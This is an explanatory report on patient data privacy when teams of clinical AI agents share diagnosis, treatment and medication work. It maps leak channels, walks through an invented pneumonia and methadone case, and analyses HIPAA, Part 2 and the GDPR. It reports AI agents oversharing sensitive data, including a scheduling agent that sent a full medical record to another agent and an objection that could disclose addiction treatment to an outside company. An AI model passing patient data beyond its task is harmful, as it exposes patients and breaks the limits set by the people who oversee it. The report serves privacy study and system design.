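# Patient data privacy when AI agents share diagnosis, treatment and medication work

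## How a team of clinical agents uses one patient's record

Clinical decision support systems are programs that help clinicians diagnose, choose treatments and prescribe safely. Older ones apply fixed rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders two drugs that clash. Research on a newer kind, built from agents, has grown quickly since 2024. An agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and tools, and chooses which tools to call and what information to pass on. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, count a system as an agent if it does at least one of four things: uses intermediate results to guide later steps, calls outside tools or databases, keeps a memory between steps, or divides work among several roles. This definition excludes a chatbot that answers a medical question in a single pass.

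Some clinical AI systems give a single case to several agents. One proposes a diagnosis, another proposes a treatment, and a third checks the medicines. Each needs part of the patient's record and passes information to the others. Privacy therefore depends on what each agent receives, what goes into its messages, where its model runs and which copies of the data remain afterwards, as well as who can log in to the hospital's computers.

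A coordinator, which may be another agent or an ordinary program, splits the case into tasks, assigns them to agents and combines their answers. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that 36% of clinical multi-agent studies use a supervising agent. Another 45% use a pipeline, in which each agent passes its output to the next, and in 9% several agents work on the same task and the system pools their answers.

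The patient's chart sits in the hospital's electronic health record (EHR). Software usually reaches it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a common standard for requesting parts of a chart, such as conditions, laboratory results or medication orders. The agent must turn a plain-language need ("recent kidney function") into a correct FHIR request. *FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 43 tasks and reports failures such as choosing the wrong tool and confusing one type of FHIR resource with another. Such mistakes can harm care and lead the agent to retrieve data the task doesn't need.

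### Seven ways for data to leave an agent

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, a benchmark for privacy in multi-agent systems, name seven channels through which patient data can travel:

1. Final output: the answer that the clinician sees.
2. Messages between agents: tasks, findings, questions and objections.
3. Tool inputs: what an agent puts into a request, such as the search terms it sends to a drug database.
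4. Tool outputs: what comes back, such as the EHR's reply to a FHIR request.
5. Shared memory: notes that agents keep for one another, during a case or across cases.
6. Logs: the running record that software keeps for debugging and audit.
7. Files: draft notes, exports, slides and saved results.

Shared memory is the least familiar of these. Spieser, Balapour and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, compare it to a blackboard. One agent extracts the facts from a patient's notes and writes them there, and another can later look up whether the patient had a given symptom without rereading the notes. This saves work, but it also means that a fact one agent needed only briefly stays available to all of them.

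### A man with pneumonia

In this invented example, a 46-year-old man comes to a US emergency department with fever, a cough and chest pain. He takes daily methadone from an opioid treatment programme, a clinic that treats opioid addiction. The hospital runs the EHR, the coordinator, the diagnosis agent and the medication agent on its own servers. The treatment agent uses a larger model that an outside company runs, so whatever enters its prompt leaves the hospital.

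The physician asks for an assessment and a plan. The diagnosis agent requests the symptoms, vital signs, chest X-ray report and blood results, and concludes that the patient has pneumonia and needs to be admitted to hospital. The treatment agent receives that conclusion and his allergies and kidney function, and proposes ceftriaxone and azithromycin, two antibiotics commonly used together for hospital patients with pneumonia.

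The medication agent then checks the proposal against much of the chart. For this job, *A multi-agent GraphRAG framework for pharmacotherapy safety verification*, which describes a research prototype, lists diagnoses, current drugs, contraindications, interactions, kidney and liver function, laboratory values, dose limits and individual risk factors. In a record that the treatment programme sent to the hospital, the agent finds methadone, 90 mg a day. Methadone and the proposed azithromycin can both lengthen the QT interval, the part of a heart tracing (ECG) that spans the contraction and electrical recovery of the heart's main chambers. If the interval grows too long, it can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) counts prescribing as a QT risk when the interval, corrected for heart rate, reaches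 500 milliseconds, or when a patient gets two or more QT-lengthening drugs without a stated reason. The proposal combines two such drugs without a stated reason, so the medication agent objects, and the treatment agent replaces azithromycin with doxycycline, which has little effect on the interval.

The table follows the data through the case. The numbers in parentheses are the channels.

| Step | Reads | Sends or writes | Leaves behind | Whose computers |
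|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator opens the case | Physician's request, chart number | Task for the diagnosis agent (2) | Case entry in shared memory (5), log entry (6) | Hospital |
| Diagnosis agent assesses | Symptoms, vital signs, X-ray report, blood results (4) | FHIR requests (3), diagnosis and severity (2) | Findings in shared memory (5), requests and replies in the log (6) | Hospital |
| Treatment agent proposes | Diagnosis, severity, allergies, kidney function (2) | Two antibiotics (2) | Prompt and answer in the hospital's log and possibly the company's (6) | Hospital and outside company |
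| Medication agent checks | Proposal (2), medication records, ECG, kidney and liver results (4) | FHIR requests (3), objection (2) | Methadone entry in the log (6) and perhaps in shared memory (5) | Hospital |
| Treatment agent revises | Objection (2) | New antibiotic plan (2) | Text of the objection, possibly in the company's log (6) | Hospital and outside company |
| Coordinator reports | Results in shared memory (5) | Summary for the physician (1), draft note and order (7) | Note in the EHR once the physician signs | Hospital |

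The physician's signature matters because current applications leave final decisions to clinicians, while agents gather and prepare information. Dinc and Ardic (2026) note this in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* and separate recommending an action from executing it. A real physician might keep the azithromycin and order more ECGs. In a prospective study at Geneva University Hospitals, Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, found that such alerts seldom changed treatment. Changing the drug and ordering more ECGs have much the same privacy implications, because the system has to read the methadone record either way.

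What the agent does with the record afterwards depends on the design. Its objection could read "this patient takes 90 mg of methadone a day from an opioid treatment programme, so avoid azithromycin", or it could read "choose an antibiotic that does not lengthen the QT interval". Both messages lead to doxycycline, and the physician's summary may look identical in the two cases, but the first also reveals to an outside company that the man is in treatment for addiction. El Yagoubi and colleagues report a real example of this pattern, in which a scheduling agent produced a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent.

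They class messages and shared memory as internal channels and the other five as external, because those five cross the system's boundary. The pneumonia case does not fit that division very well. The objection is a message between two agents on the same team, but it still crosses the hospital's boundary because the recipient's model runs elsewhere. An auditor therefore needs to know where every agent's model runs as well as which agents exchange messages.

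### Why split the work at all

Ferber and colleagues built MIRA, a single agent that can do the whole job in simulation. It takes the history, orders tests, makes the diagnosis and prescribes inside a sandboxed FHIR record. It correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for board-certified physicians working under the same conditions. Its accuracy on pneumonia, one of its weaker diseases, was 72.4% in a larger set of cases. A physician reviewed prescriptions for a sample of 56 patients and found no QT risk or unsafe opioid prescribing.

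The best evidence for splitting work among agents comes from heavy workloads. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language models batches of 5 to 80 mixed tasks: finding research abstracts, pulling fields from discharge notes and calculating doses. Either a single agent handled the whole batch, or a coordinator sent each task to its own worker with one tool. With five tasks, the workers scored 90.6% and the single agent 73.1%. With eighty, the workers scored 65.3% and the single agent 16.6%. Klang and colleagues favour the explanation that each worker receives only the text that matters for one decision. This also helps privacy, because each worker sees less of the patient's chart.

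It is less clear how far the result applies to the man with pneumonia. His three tasks depend on each other, so the agents have to exchange messages, whereas the tasks in those batches were unrelated and the workers never needed to confer. The experiment also used curated data sets and left out clinical judgement. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, a team of agents reliably beat single models at spotting warning signs only when its prompts contained clinical guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, argues that an agent team should be compared with the strongest simpler workflow that can do the same task.

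Splitting the work among agents also creates privacy risks. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles and lists privacy among seven main problems, because agents that work together often have to share sensitive data, which gives attackers more places to look and makes audits harder. A single agent gathers everything it reads into one prompt. A team can show each agent less of the record, but only if someone decides what each agent sees and controls the extra messages and memory that teamwork creates.

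### What real systems do with the data

Confidentiality keeps patient data from outsiders, while data minimisation also limits what insiders receive, so that each person or agent gets only the data its task requires. El Yagoubi and colleagues insist on this distinction because agents inside one trusted system can still overshare, and every unnecessary copy is another that an intruder could find.

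RESCUE, a system at Boston Children's Hospital, handles confidentiality carefully. It runs four agents in a fixed order to find children who may need genetic testing for a rare disease (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026). The first sorts diagnosis and test codes, the second trains a statistical model, the third applies the model across the hospital's patients, and the fourth reads the notes of those who score highest. Every call to a language model goes to a hospital-approved endpoint on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The team turned off tracing, which records the details of each run, and web browsing, which could have put patient details in a search query. This limits the patient data that can reach two of the channels, logs (6) and tool inputs (3). Liu and colleagues state that no protected health information, the identifiable health data that the US law HIPAA covers, leaves the hospital's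 firewall. The system does save results locally after each patient so that an interrupted run can resume, and somebody has to look after those files (7).

RESCUE also reads fairly little of each chart, though partly for other reasons. The third agent scored 175,842 patients from their diagnosis codes. In normal use, the fourth handles only the top-ranked patients. It starts from summaries of each note's metadata, then reads at most ten notes per patient. Liu and colleagues present this sampling as a way to make fewer model calls. As a side effect, it leaves most of each chart unread, but it gives the highest priority to notes that mention genetics or sequencing, which many families would consider among the most sensitive.

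Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator spreads data much more widely. Blondeel, Preston and colleagues built it for tumour boards, the meetings where specialists discuss cancer cases, and describe it in *Demo: Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* (2025). A coordinator manages agents for patient history, radiology, clinical trials and other subjects. The agents work through a group chat in Microsoft Teams, use a shared memory, keep an auditable trail of intermediate results and can send their output to Word and PowerPoint. Clinicians can trace where a statement came from, which is a safety benefit. But the same features also put patient data into channels 2, 5, 6 and 7, and everyone in the chat can see the conversation.

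Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan instead runs its model on site. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes one server inside the hospital's closed network, running a model whose weights anyone can download. An agent there can give documents to a subagent and get back only its conclusion. This is mainly meant to save room in the first agent's prompt, but it also means less information passes back to that agent. Data still accumulates on the local system, because the platform keeps past conversations that the model can search and provides a workspace for files.

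*A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues, 2026) describes Symptio, a Slovak prototype that takes a patient's history before an appointment. A single structured data object with set fields links its two agents, so a reviewer can see at once what may pass between them. The fields include current medication, though, so the man's methadone would pass through with everything else. Somebody still has to decide which fields to include.

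Few of these systems are used in daily patient care. The clearest example is at Stanford, where an automated chart summariser is in use and being monitored, as Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues report in *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*. A related Stanford system builds a lasting graph of each patient's history, which agents query instead of rereading the raw chart each time. Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues (2026) tested it on the records of 1,180 patients in *VISTA Architect* and found that 96.4% of the extracted facts were correct. The graph's base layer has a median of 3,608 entries per patient. It is effectively a second, better organised copy of the record and needs the same protection as the original.

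LLENS has run on the Hokkaido network since 14 September 2026, but its connection to the EHR is still under construction, so staff give it exported files. Its five demonstrations on the hospital's server used synthetic data. Liu and colleagues evaluated RESCUE on past records at one hospital. The published test of the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator covers a single agent and the de-identified records of 71 patients, and Microsoft describes Stanford, Johns Hopkins and other centres as "exploring" it. MIRA has worked only in its sandbox, and Symptio only on 100 simulated cases. This is typical of the field. Xu and colleagues examined 223 studies and found that most research is still in benchmarks and controlled settings, and *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, a scoping review, notes that many advanced platforms remain restricted to research use. As a result, there is little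 evidence about privacy in daily practice.

### When a flow is proper

Privacy researchers often use contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to explain why the same fact may go to one recipient and not to another, which neither confidentiality nor minimisation explains. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper if its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and terms of sharing fit the norms of the setting, so information is not simply private or public.

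The treatment programme (sender) tells the hospital (recipient) the man's (subject) daily methadone dose (type), on the understanding that the hospital will use it to treat him safely (terms). Most people would call that proper, and the same flow continues when the medication agent reads the record. Changing the recipient to an agent that books follow-up appointments would make the flow improper, even though the information stays in the hospital. Narrowing the type to "avoid drugs that lengthen the QT interval" would make a message to the outside company's model much easier to defend. Changing the terms so that the company may keep the text to improve its products would be a problem even with a familiar recipient.

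El Yagoubi and colleagues simplify this idea so that software can be tested against it. They put a patient's sensitive fields in a "vault", *V*, and mark the fields a task requires as the allowed set, *A*. A leak occurs when a field in *V* but not in *A* appears in any of the seven channels. Because the wording may have changed, a program scores how closely the channel's content matches the field and counts a leak when the score passes a threshold. The allowed set can differ between channels, so the methadone dose might be allowed in a message to the medication agent but forbidden in a saved file.

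An allowed set, which records the facts each agent may receive, gives an auditor something to measure, and it works for small facts as well as large ones. For example, doctors use the CURB-65 score to decide whether someone with pneumonia needs admission. The only age information it uses is whether the patient is 65 or older, so an agent calculating the score doesn't need his date of birth. However, an allowed set doesn't include the terms of sharing. It records that the dose may reach the medication agent, but not whether the hospital is using the dose to choose tonight's antibiotic or to train a model six months later. Law and contracts have to set those limits.

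## Which US rules govern each transfer

Most of the limits on the man's data come from two sets of US federal rules, though state law can add more. The larger set is the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. It applies to "covered entities" (health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and care providers that bill electronically) and the companies that handle PHI for them. The other is 42 CFR Part 2, which protects records from substance-use treatment programmes, including the one that sent the hospital his methadone record.

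HHS wrote these rules for people and organisations, so an auditor has to translate each step of the case into legal terms. The translation often depends on a fact that the software doesn't display, such as which company runs a server.

### Four questions for each transfer

1. Who operates the sender and the recipient? The answer is always a legal entity: the hospital, the treatment programme, the model company. An agent's name or role makes no difference here.
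2. Is the transfer a use or a disclosure? Under the definitions in 45 CFR 160.103, sharing or analysing PHI inside the entity that holds it is a use. Releasing it to anyone outside, or giving an outsider access to it, is a disclosure.
3. What is the purpose? Under HIPAA, a hospital needs no signed permission from the patient to use PHI for treatment, payment or "health care operations", which include quality review and staff training. Most other purposes need the patient's signed authorisation or a specific legal ground.
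4. Does the record have special protection? Part 2, HIPAA's rule on psychotherapy notes and stricter state laws can each change the result.

Suppose the diagnosis agent reports "pneumonia, needs admission" to both the coordinator and the treatment agent. The message to the coordinator is a use, because the hospital runs both the diagnosis agent and the coordinator. The message to the treatment agent becomes a disclosure once its text is sent in a prompt to the outside company's servers, even if the treatment agent's program runs in the hospital and only its model runs elsewhere.

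The table applies the four questions to the whole case.

| Transfer | Sender and recipient | Use or disclosure | Purpose | Limit on the amount | Special protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methadone record arrives | Treatment programme to hospital | Disclosure | Treatment | Part 2's own limit; HIPAA's minimum necessary standard does not apply | Part 2: written consent |
| Diagnosis agent reads symptoms, X-ray report and blood results | Hospital to hospital | Use | Treatment | Role-based access | Usually none |
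| Treatment agent's model receives diagnosis, allergies and kidney function | Hospital to outside company | Disclosure to a business associate | Treatment, on the hospital's behalf | Minimum necessary (on the safer reading) and the contract | Usually none |
| Medication agent reads the methadone record | Hospital to hospital | Use | Treatment | Role-based access | Part 2 |
| Medication agent's objection reaches the treatment agent's model | Hospital to outside company | Disclosure to a business associate | Treatment, on the hospital's behalf | Minimum necessary (on the safer reading) and the contract | Part 2, if the message reveals the methadone treatment |
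| Company passes the prompt to its cloud host | Outside company to subcontractor | Disclosure | Running the same service | Minimum necessary and the subcontract | Part 2, if the prompt reveals the methadone treatment |
| Company reuses the prompt to improve its products | Within the outside company | Use | The company's own | Allowed only if both the contract and HIPAA permit it | Part 2, if the prompt reveals the methadone treatment |
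| Physician reads the summary | Hospital to hospital | Use | Treatment | Role-based access | Part 2, if the summary repeats the programme's record |

### How much of the record may move

Under 45 CFR 164.502(b)(1), a covered entity or business associate must make "reasonable efforts" to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The duty applies when it uses PHI, discloses it, or requests it from another covered entity or business associate.

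Paragraph (b)(2) lists six exceptions. Five have little bearing on a team of clinical agents. They cover disclosures to the patient, disclosures the patient has authorised, disclosures to HHS for enforcement, disclosures that another law requires, and steps needed to comply with HIPAA. The remaining one, the treatment exception, covers "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment".

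Because of this exception, HIPAA does not require the treatment programme to justify every line of the medication history it sends to the hospital. The exception covers disclosures and requests but not uses. HHS included uses in four of the other five exceptions, so the omission looks deliberate. The exception also applies only when the party receiving or requesting the data is a health care provider.

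Where the standard does apply, 45 CFR 164.514(d) turns it into duties that an auditor can check:

- For uses, the hospital must identify which members of its workforce, or which classes of them, need PHI for their jobs. It must also identify the categories of PHI that each needs and any conditions on access, then make reasonable efforts to keep access within those limits. This is role-based access.
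- For routine disclosures, the hospital must have a policy or standard protocol that limits what it sends. For other disclosures, it must set criteria and review each one individually.
- For requests to other covered entities, the same split between routine and individual review applies.
- In all three situations, the hospital may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

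The first prompt to the treatment agent's model is routine because it is much the same in most pneumonia cases. The hospital can therefore write one protocol listing the data the prompt may include (diagnosis, severity, allergies and kidney function) instead of reviewing each prompt individually. This protocol is equivalent to an allowed set in *AgentLeak*, but it has legal force.

The medication agent's objection is harder to treat as routine because the agent composes it freely and could include anything it has read. Having a person review each objection would cancel much of the benefit of automation. If the hospital sets the form of an objection in advance, objections become routine too.

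HIPAA also lets a hospital rely, when reasonable, on some requesters' judgement of what they need. These requesters include other covered entities, and professionals on the hospital's staff or under contract to it who state that they are asking for the minimum. An agent that asks for "full medication history" is not a covered entity or such a professional, so the hospital probably cannot rely on its request and has to limit what it shares through its own policy.

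### When the hospital runs the agent

The diagnosis and medication agents run on the hospital's servers, so their reading of patient records counts as a use, and the treatment exception doesn't apply. HHS guidance still accepts policies that let doctors and nurses involved in a patient's treatment see the entire record as needed, provided that the policy states this and gives a reason. The hospital doesn't have to conduct a review each time a doctor opens a chart.

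It is unclear whether an agent has the same freedom. On one reading, the agent is the physician's tool, so it may read the whole chart because the physician may do so to treat the man. The wording gives this reading some support, because the role-based rules cover "persons or classes of persons" in the workforce and a program is not a person.

On the other reading, each agent needs its own limits. The general duty in 164.502(b)(1) applies to every use and depends on that use's purpose, whether a person or a program carries it out. The duty also requires reasonable effort, and stopping a program from reading a category of data it never needs takes less effort than restricting in advance a doctor who has to improvise at the bedside.

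The second reading is a better basis for policy. Taken to its logical conclusion, the first would let an agent that only books follow-up appointments read the man's addiction history, as long as a doctor had started the agent. A hospital can avoid the dispute by listing each agent in its access policy as it would a class of staff, with the agent's task, the categories of PHI it needs and any conditions on its access. The medication agent's entry would be long because checking for interactions requires much of the chart, and the hospital should record that reason.

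### When an outside company runs the model

The treatment agent's prompt goes to a company that sells computing, and lawyers can read the treatment exception in two ways here.

Under the narrow reading, which follows the rule's wording, the company is not a health care provider because it does not furnish health care or bill for it. The hospital's prompt to the company is therefore not exempt from the minimum necessary standard, even though the hospital's purpose is treatment.

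On the broad reading, the company receives the data only to help the hospital treat the man, so the recipient is in substance the hospital, which is a provider. This reading is most convincing when the data comes from a third party. If another clinic sent his records straight to the company at the hospital's request, it would be natural to regard the request as the hospital's own.

A hospital gains little by arguing for the broad reading when the data starts inside the hospital. That reading treats the company as an extension of the hospital, so sending it a prompt resembles an internal use, which the exception doesn't cover. The hospital must limit what it sends under either reading, so it should plan on the narrow one.

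The exception would cover the disclosure if the hospital instead sent the case to an outside practice of infectious-disease physicians who used the same model, because the practice is a provider. The practice would need its own contract with the model company.

### Contracts down the chain

A business associate is a company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI while performing a service for a covered entity. The model company becomes one when it takes on that work, even if it hasn't signed a contract. If the hospital sends it PHI before they have a contract, the hospital has broken the Privacy Rule. A doctor who pastes the man's chart into a personal chatbot account creates the same problem.

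Under HHS's guidance on cloud computing, a company that stores encrypted PHI is a business associate even when it has no key, so it still needs a contract. The exception for "conduits", such as postal services and internet providers, is limited to companies that only carry data from one place to another.

Under 45 CFR 164.504(e), the contract must state what the company may do with the PHI and forbid anything else. It must require the company to follow HIPAA's Security Rule, report improper uses and breaches, help the hospital answer patients' requests for their records, bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible.

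That last duty matters because a hosted model often depends on several companies. Suppose the hospital buys the treatment agent from a software firm. The firm sends prompts to a model developer and stores its logs with a separate service. The developer rents servers from a cloud provider. All four companies handle PHI, so they are all business associates. The hospital must sign a contract only with the software firm. The firm signs with the model developer and the logging service, and the developer signs with the cloud provider. No contract in the chain may permit more than the one above it, and each company answers directly to HHS for its own violations.

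The hospital can therefore comply with HIPAA without knowing who holds the man's data three companies away. An auditor should ask the first company for a full list of subcontractors and of every feature that sends prompts elsewhere, such as web search, debugging tools or human review for misuse. The RESCUE team in Boston turned off two such features, tracing and web browsing.

The most contested contract term is whether the company may reuse the prompts. A business associate generally may not use or disclose PHI in ways the hospital itself could not. One exception lets the contract permit uses for the company's "proper management and administration", which HIPAA does not define. The better argument is that this phrase covers tasks involved in running the business, such as accounting and legal compliance, and that building a product for other customers goes well beyond it. A company could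 still argue that it covers improving its model. The company also needs the contract's permission to de-identify PHI for its own purposes. The hospital can settle most of these questions by adding a sentence to the contract that forbids training on its prompts and outputs.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

HHS has amended the Privacy Rule for the first time since these agent systems came into wider use. It published the final rule on 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848), and the rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's 3 December 2026 report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Covered entities and business associates have until 19 July 2027 to comply (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*).

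The January 2021 proposal behind it could have mattered a good deal to clinical agents. According to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, the proposal included a new exception to the minimum necessary standard for care coordination and case management, which means arranging one patient's care across different organisations. A month before HHS expected to finish the rule, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still thought the final version might include the exception, which it described as covering disclosures that involve health plans.

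HHS probably did not adopt the exception. Hellman reports that the final rule adopts "many" of the 2021 proposals, with modifications, but does not list the exception among the changes. GAO's report doesn't mention it either. Both are summaries, however, and could have omitted it. Before a hospital or insurer builds a system that relies on the exception, its lawyers should check for it in the amended text of 164.502(b)(2). Even if it is there, it cannot apply before 19 January 2027, so only the six existing exceptions are available for now.

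An exception would not change the outcome in the man's case, because HIPAA already exempts disclosures to providers for treatment. It would matter more to an insurer whose care-management agent requested his hospital record, since an insurer is not a provider.

HHS did change the care coordination rules in two other ways. As Hellman explains, the rule clarifies that health care operations include coordinating care for individuals as well as populations. It also expressly permits disclosures to social services agencies, community organisations and home-care providers for care coordination that counts as treatment or operations. Those disclosures remain subject to the minimum necessary standard, Part 2 and stricter state law. If the hospital later adds an agent that arranges meals for the man after he goes home, it may tell the meal service his address and discharge date, but the service doesn't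 need to know about the methadone.

Hellman explains that the transition terms give extra time to business associate contracts that complied with HIPAA before 19 November 2026, provided that nobody renews or modifies them between 19 January and 19 July 2027. Such a contract counts as compliant until its next renewal or change, or until 18 January 2028 if that comes first. A hospital that amends its contract with an AI vendor in April 2027, perhaps to add a newer model, loses the extra time and must meet the July deadline.

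From July 2027, a covered entity must also answer a patient's request for records within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one extension of up to 30 days. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) adds that HHS has defined "electronic health record" broadly to include imaging, laboratory and billing data that clinicians and their staff consult. The right of access already covers records that a provider uses to make decisions about a patient. These may well include an agent's saved findings, in which case the hospital must be able to find them in shared memory and hand them over within the deadline.

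### The stalled Security Rule proposal

HIPAA's Privacy Rule governs who may have PHI, and its Security Rule governs how organisations protect PHI in electronic form. The current Security Rule requires each covered entity and business associate to analyse its risks, control access, give every user a unique identifier and have a way to examine system activity. These duties already apply to electronic PHI in an agent's prompts, memory and files.

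HHS proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule on 6 January 2025. It would make encryption and multi-factor login mandatory with few exceptions, and organisations would have to inventory their technology and map how electronic PHI moves through their systems. Business associates would have to give their clients written proof each year that they had the required safeguards. CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026) notes that the proposal explicitly extends to AI systems that handle patient data.

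The proposal is still pending and has no legal force. The government's 2026 agenda moved it to "long-term action" and changed the projected date for a final decision from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that the date is an estimate HHS can change again, and that the existing rule applies in the meantime.

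HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on its proposed overhaul of the HIPAA Security Rule. A group of hospital technology executives joined more than 100 health systems and other providers in asking HHS to withdraw the proposal because of its cost and timetable, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The EHR Association (2026), the trade body for record-system vendors, makes a narrower objection in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* that HHS would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk the most.

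A hospital building an agent system today does not have to follow the draft. The proposed map of data movements is still worth making, because answering the four questions above requires something like it.

### The methadone record

Part 2 is older than HIPAA and stricter. Congress wanted people to seek treatment for addiction without fear that their records would be used against them. Part 2 covers substance-use treatment programmes that have federal support. Federal certification counts as support, so the rule applies to the man's opioid treatment programme.

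Whether Part 2 protects a fact depends on where the hospital got it. If the man tells the emergency physician that he takes methadone and the physician writes it down, the note is ordinary PHI, but the record the programme sent is a Part 2 record. The same 90 mg dose can appear twice in one chart with a different legal status each time, and an agent that reads both entries will not distinguish them unless the hospital has labelled them.

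The programme generally needs the man's written consent to send the record. A 2024 HHS rule, with a compliance date of 16 February 2026, lets him sign once for all future uses and disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations (National Law Review, *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices*, 2025). The form can describe the recipients by type, such as "my treating providers", so he may never see the model company's name. The programme must send a copy of the consent, or a clear explanation of its scope, with the record.

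Part 2 has an exception for medical emergencies in which the programme cannot obtain consent in advance. The man is awake and able to sign, so the hospital shouldn't rely on that exception. Part 2 also limits every disclosure to the information necessary for its purpose, including disclosures for treatment, which HIPAA exempts from its own limit. The programme could properly send the hospital his dose, start date and latest ECG while withholding his attendance record.

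The 2024 rule's biggest change was to onward sharing. Previously, the hospital would generally have needed new written consent to pass the record to someone else. Now, if the patient has signed the single consent, a covered entity or business associate that receives the record may share it again as HIPAA allows. The hospital may therefore send Part 2 information to the model company, under a business associate contract and within the minimum necessary standard. If the patient's consent is narrower, the hospital must check what it permits before any agent forwards the data.

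The medication agent could have written its objection with or without mentioning the patient's methadone treatment. Both versions lead to doxycycline, so the one that mentions methadone is hard to defend under the minimum necessary standard, even though the patient's consent allows the hospital to share the record with the company.

Wherever the record goes, nobody may use it, or testimony about its contents, against the patient in civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceedings without his specific written consent or a court order. HIPAA alone would let a hospital answer some subpoenas without his agreement.

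The 2024 rule explicitly exempts a covered entity or business associate from having to segregate records it receives under the single consent. But the recipient must still obey the restriction on legal proceedings, which it can't do if it can no longer identify those records. If an agent copies the methadone dose into shared memory without its source, and the text later reaches the model company's log, a clerk who answers a subpoena two years afterwards will see an ordinary medication entry. The practical solution is to keep the record in the main chart and label every copy with its source. The label should also show which kind of consent the man gave, because the exemption applies only to records received under the single consent.

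The National Law Review notes that a programme must still let patients request restrictions after they give the single consent, though this is weaker than a right to refuse. By 16 February 2026, every covered entity, including the hospital, had to describe in its privacy notice how it may use and disclose Part 2 records, even if it doesn't treat addiction. HHS made that change in *HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024). A Texas court later struck down the rule's reproductive-health provisions but left those on substance-use records in place.

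### Psychotherapy notes and state law

HIPAA gives psychotherapy notes more protection than the rest of the chart. These are a therapist's own notes on what a patient said in counselling, kept separate from the main record. They don't include prescriptions, diagnoses, test results or treatment plans. With few exceptions, anyone other than the therapist who wrote the notes needs the patient's signed authorisation to use them, even for treatment. Part 2 now has a similar category for substance-use counselling notes, which the single consent doesn't cover. None of the three agents needs either kind of note to treat pneumonia, so the hospital should block both at the source.

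Where a state law protects privacy more strictly than HIPAA, the hospital must follow it. Many states have special rules for HIV, mental health or genetic information. Two recent state laws also affect the design of the system. California requires businesses that store certain sensitive records, including those on abortion and gender-affirming care, to be able to separate them and restrict who can open them, a step that the federal rule on addiction records makes optional. Texas requires providers to keep electronic health records physically in the United States, including any that a cloud company holds for them. A Texas hospital would therefore have to find out whether its prompts count as part of the record and where the model company stores them.

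## Which rules apply in Europe, the UK and Canada

If the same man arrived with the same pneumonia at a public hospital in Spain that used the same agents, his data would come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018. The GDPR regulates "processing", which covers nearly everything anyone can do with personal data. It doesn't separate uses from disclosures as HIPAA does, so the same principles apply to a FHIR request inside the hospital, a message between two agents and a prompt sent to another company.

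Article 9 of the GDPR puts all health data in a special category and forbids anyone to process it unless one of ten exceptions applies. The GDPR has no separate rule for addiction treatment records like 42 CFR Part 2 in the US, so a patient's methadone dose and temperature get the same protection, wherever the hospital got the information. Member states may add their own conditions. France, for example, requires companies that host patient records to hold a special certificate.

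### Who answers for each agent

A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital is the controller because it decides to treat the man and to use agents for the work. The firm that sells and runs the treatment agent is the hospital's processor, and the company that hosts the model is a sub-processor. The treatment programme that sends his methadone record is a separate controller.

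Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between the hospital, as controller, and the vendor, as processor, much as HIPAA does with business associates. But the vendor also needs the hospital's written authorisation before it brings in another company to host the model. If the authorisation is general, the vendor must tell the hospital about each planned change so that it can object. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national authorities, says in Opinion 22/2024 that a controller should have the identity of every sub-processor readily available. A European hospital therefore can't leave subcontractors further down the chain to its vendor, as a US hospital can.

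The fullest official advice on agents is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. It classifies outside services by the data they receive. If the medication agent asks a drug database whether azithromycin lengthens the QT interval, and nothing links the query to a person, the database company has no role under data protection law. If the query includes the man's details, the company becomes a processor. When an agent runs entirely on local machines, there is no outside party to classify. The AEPD expects the controller to document every data flow and each party's role in it.

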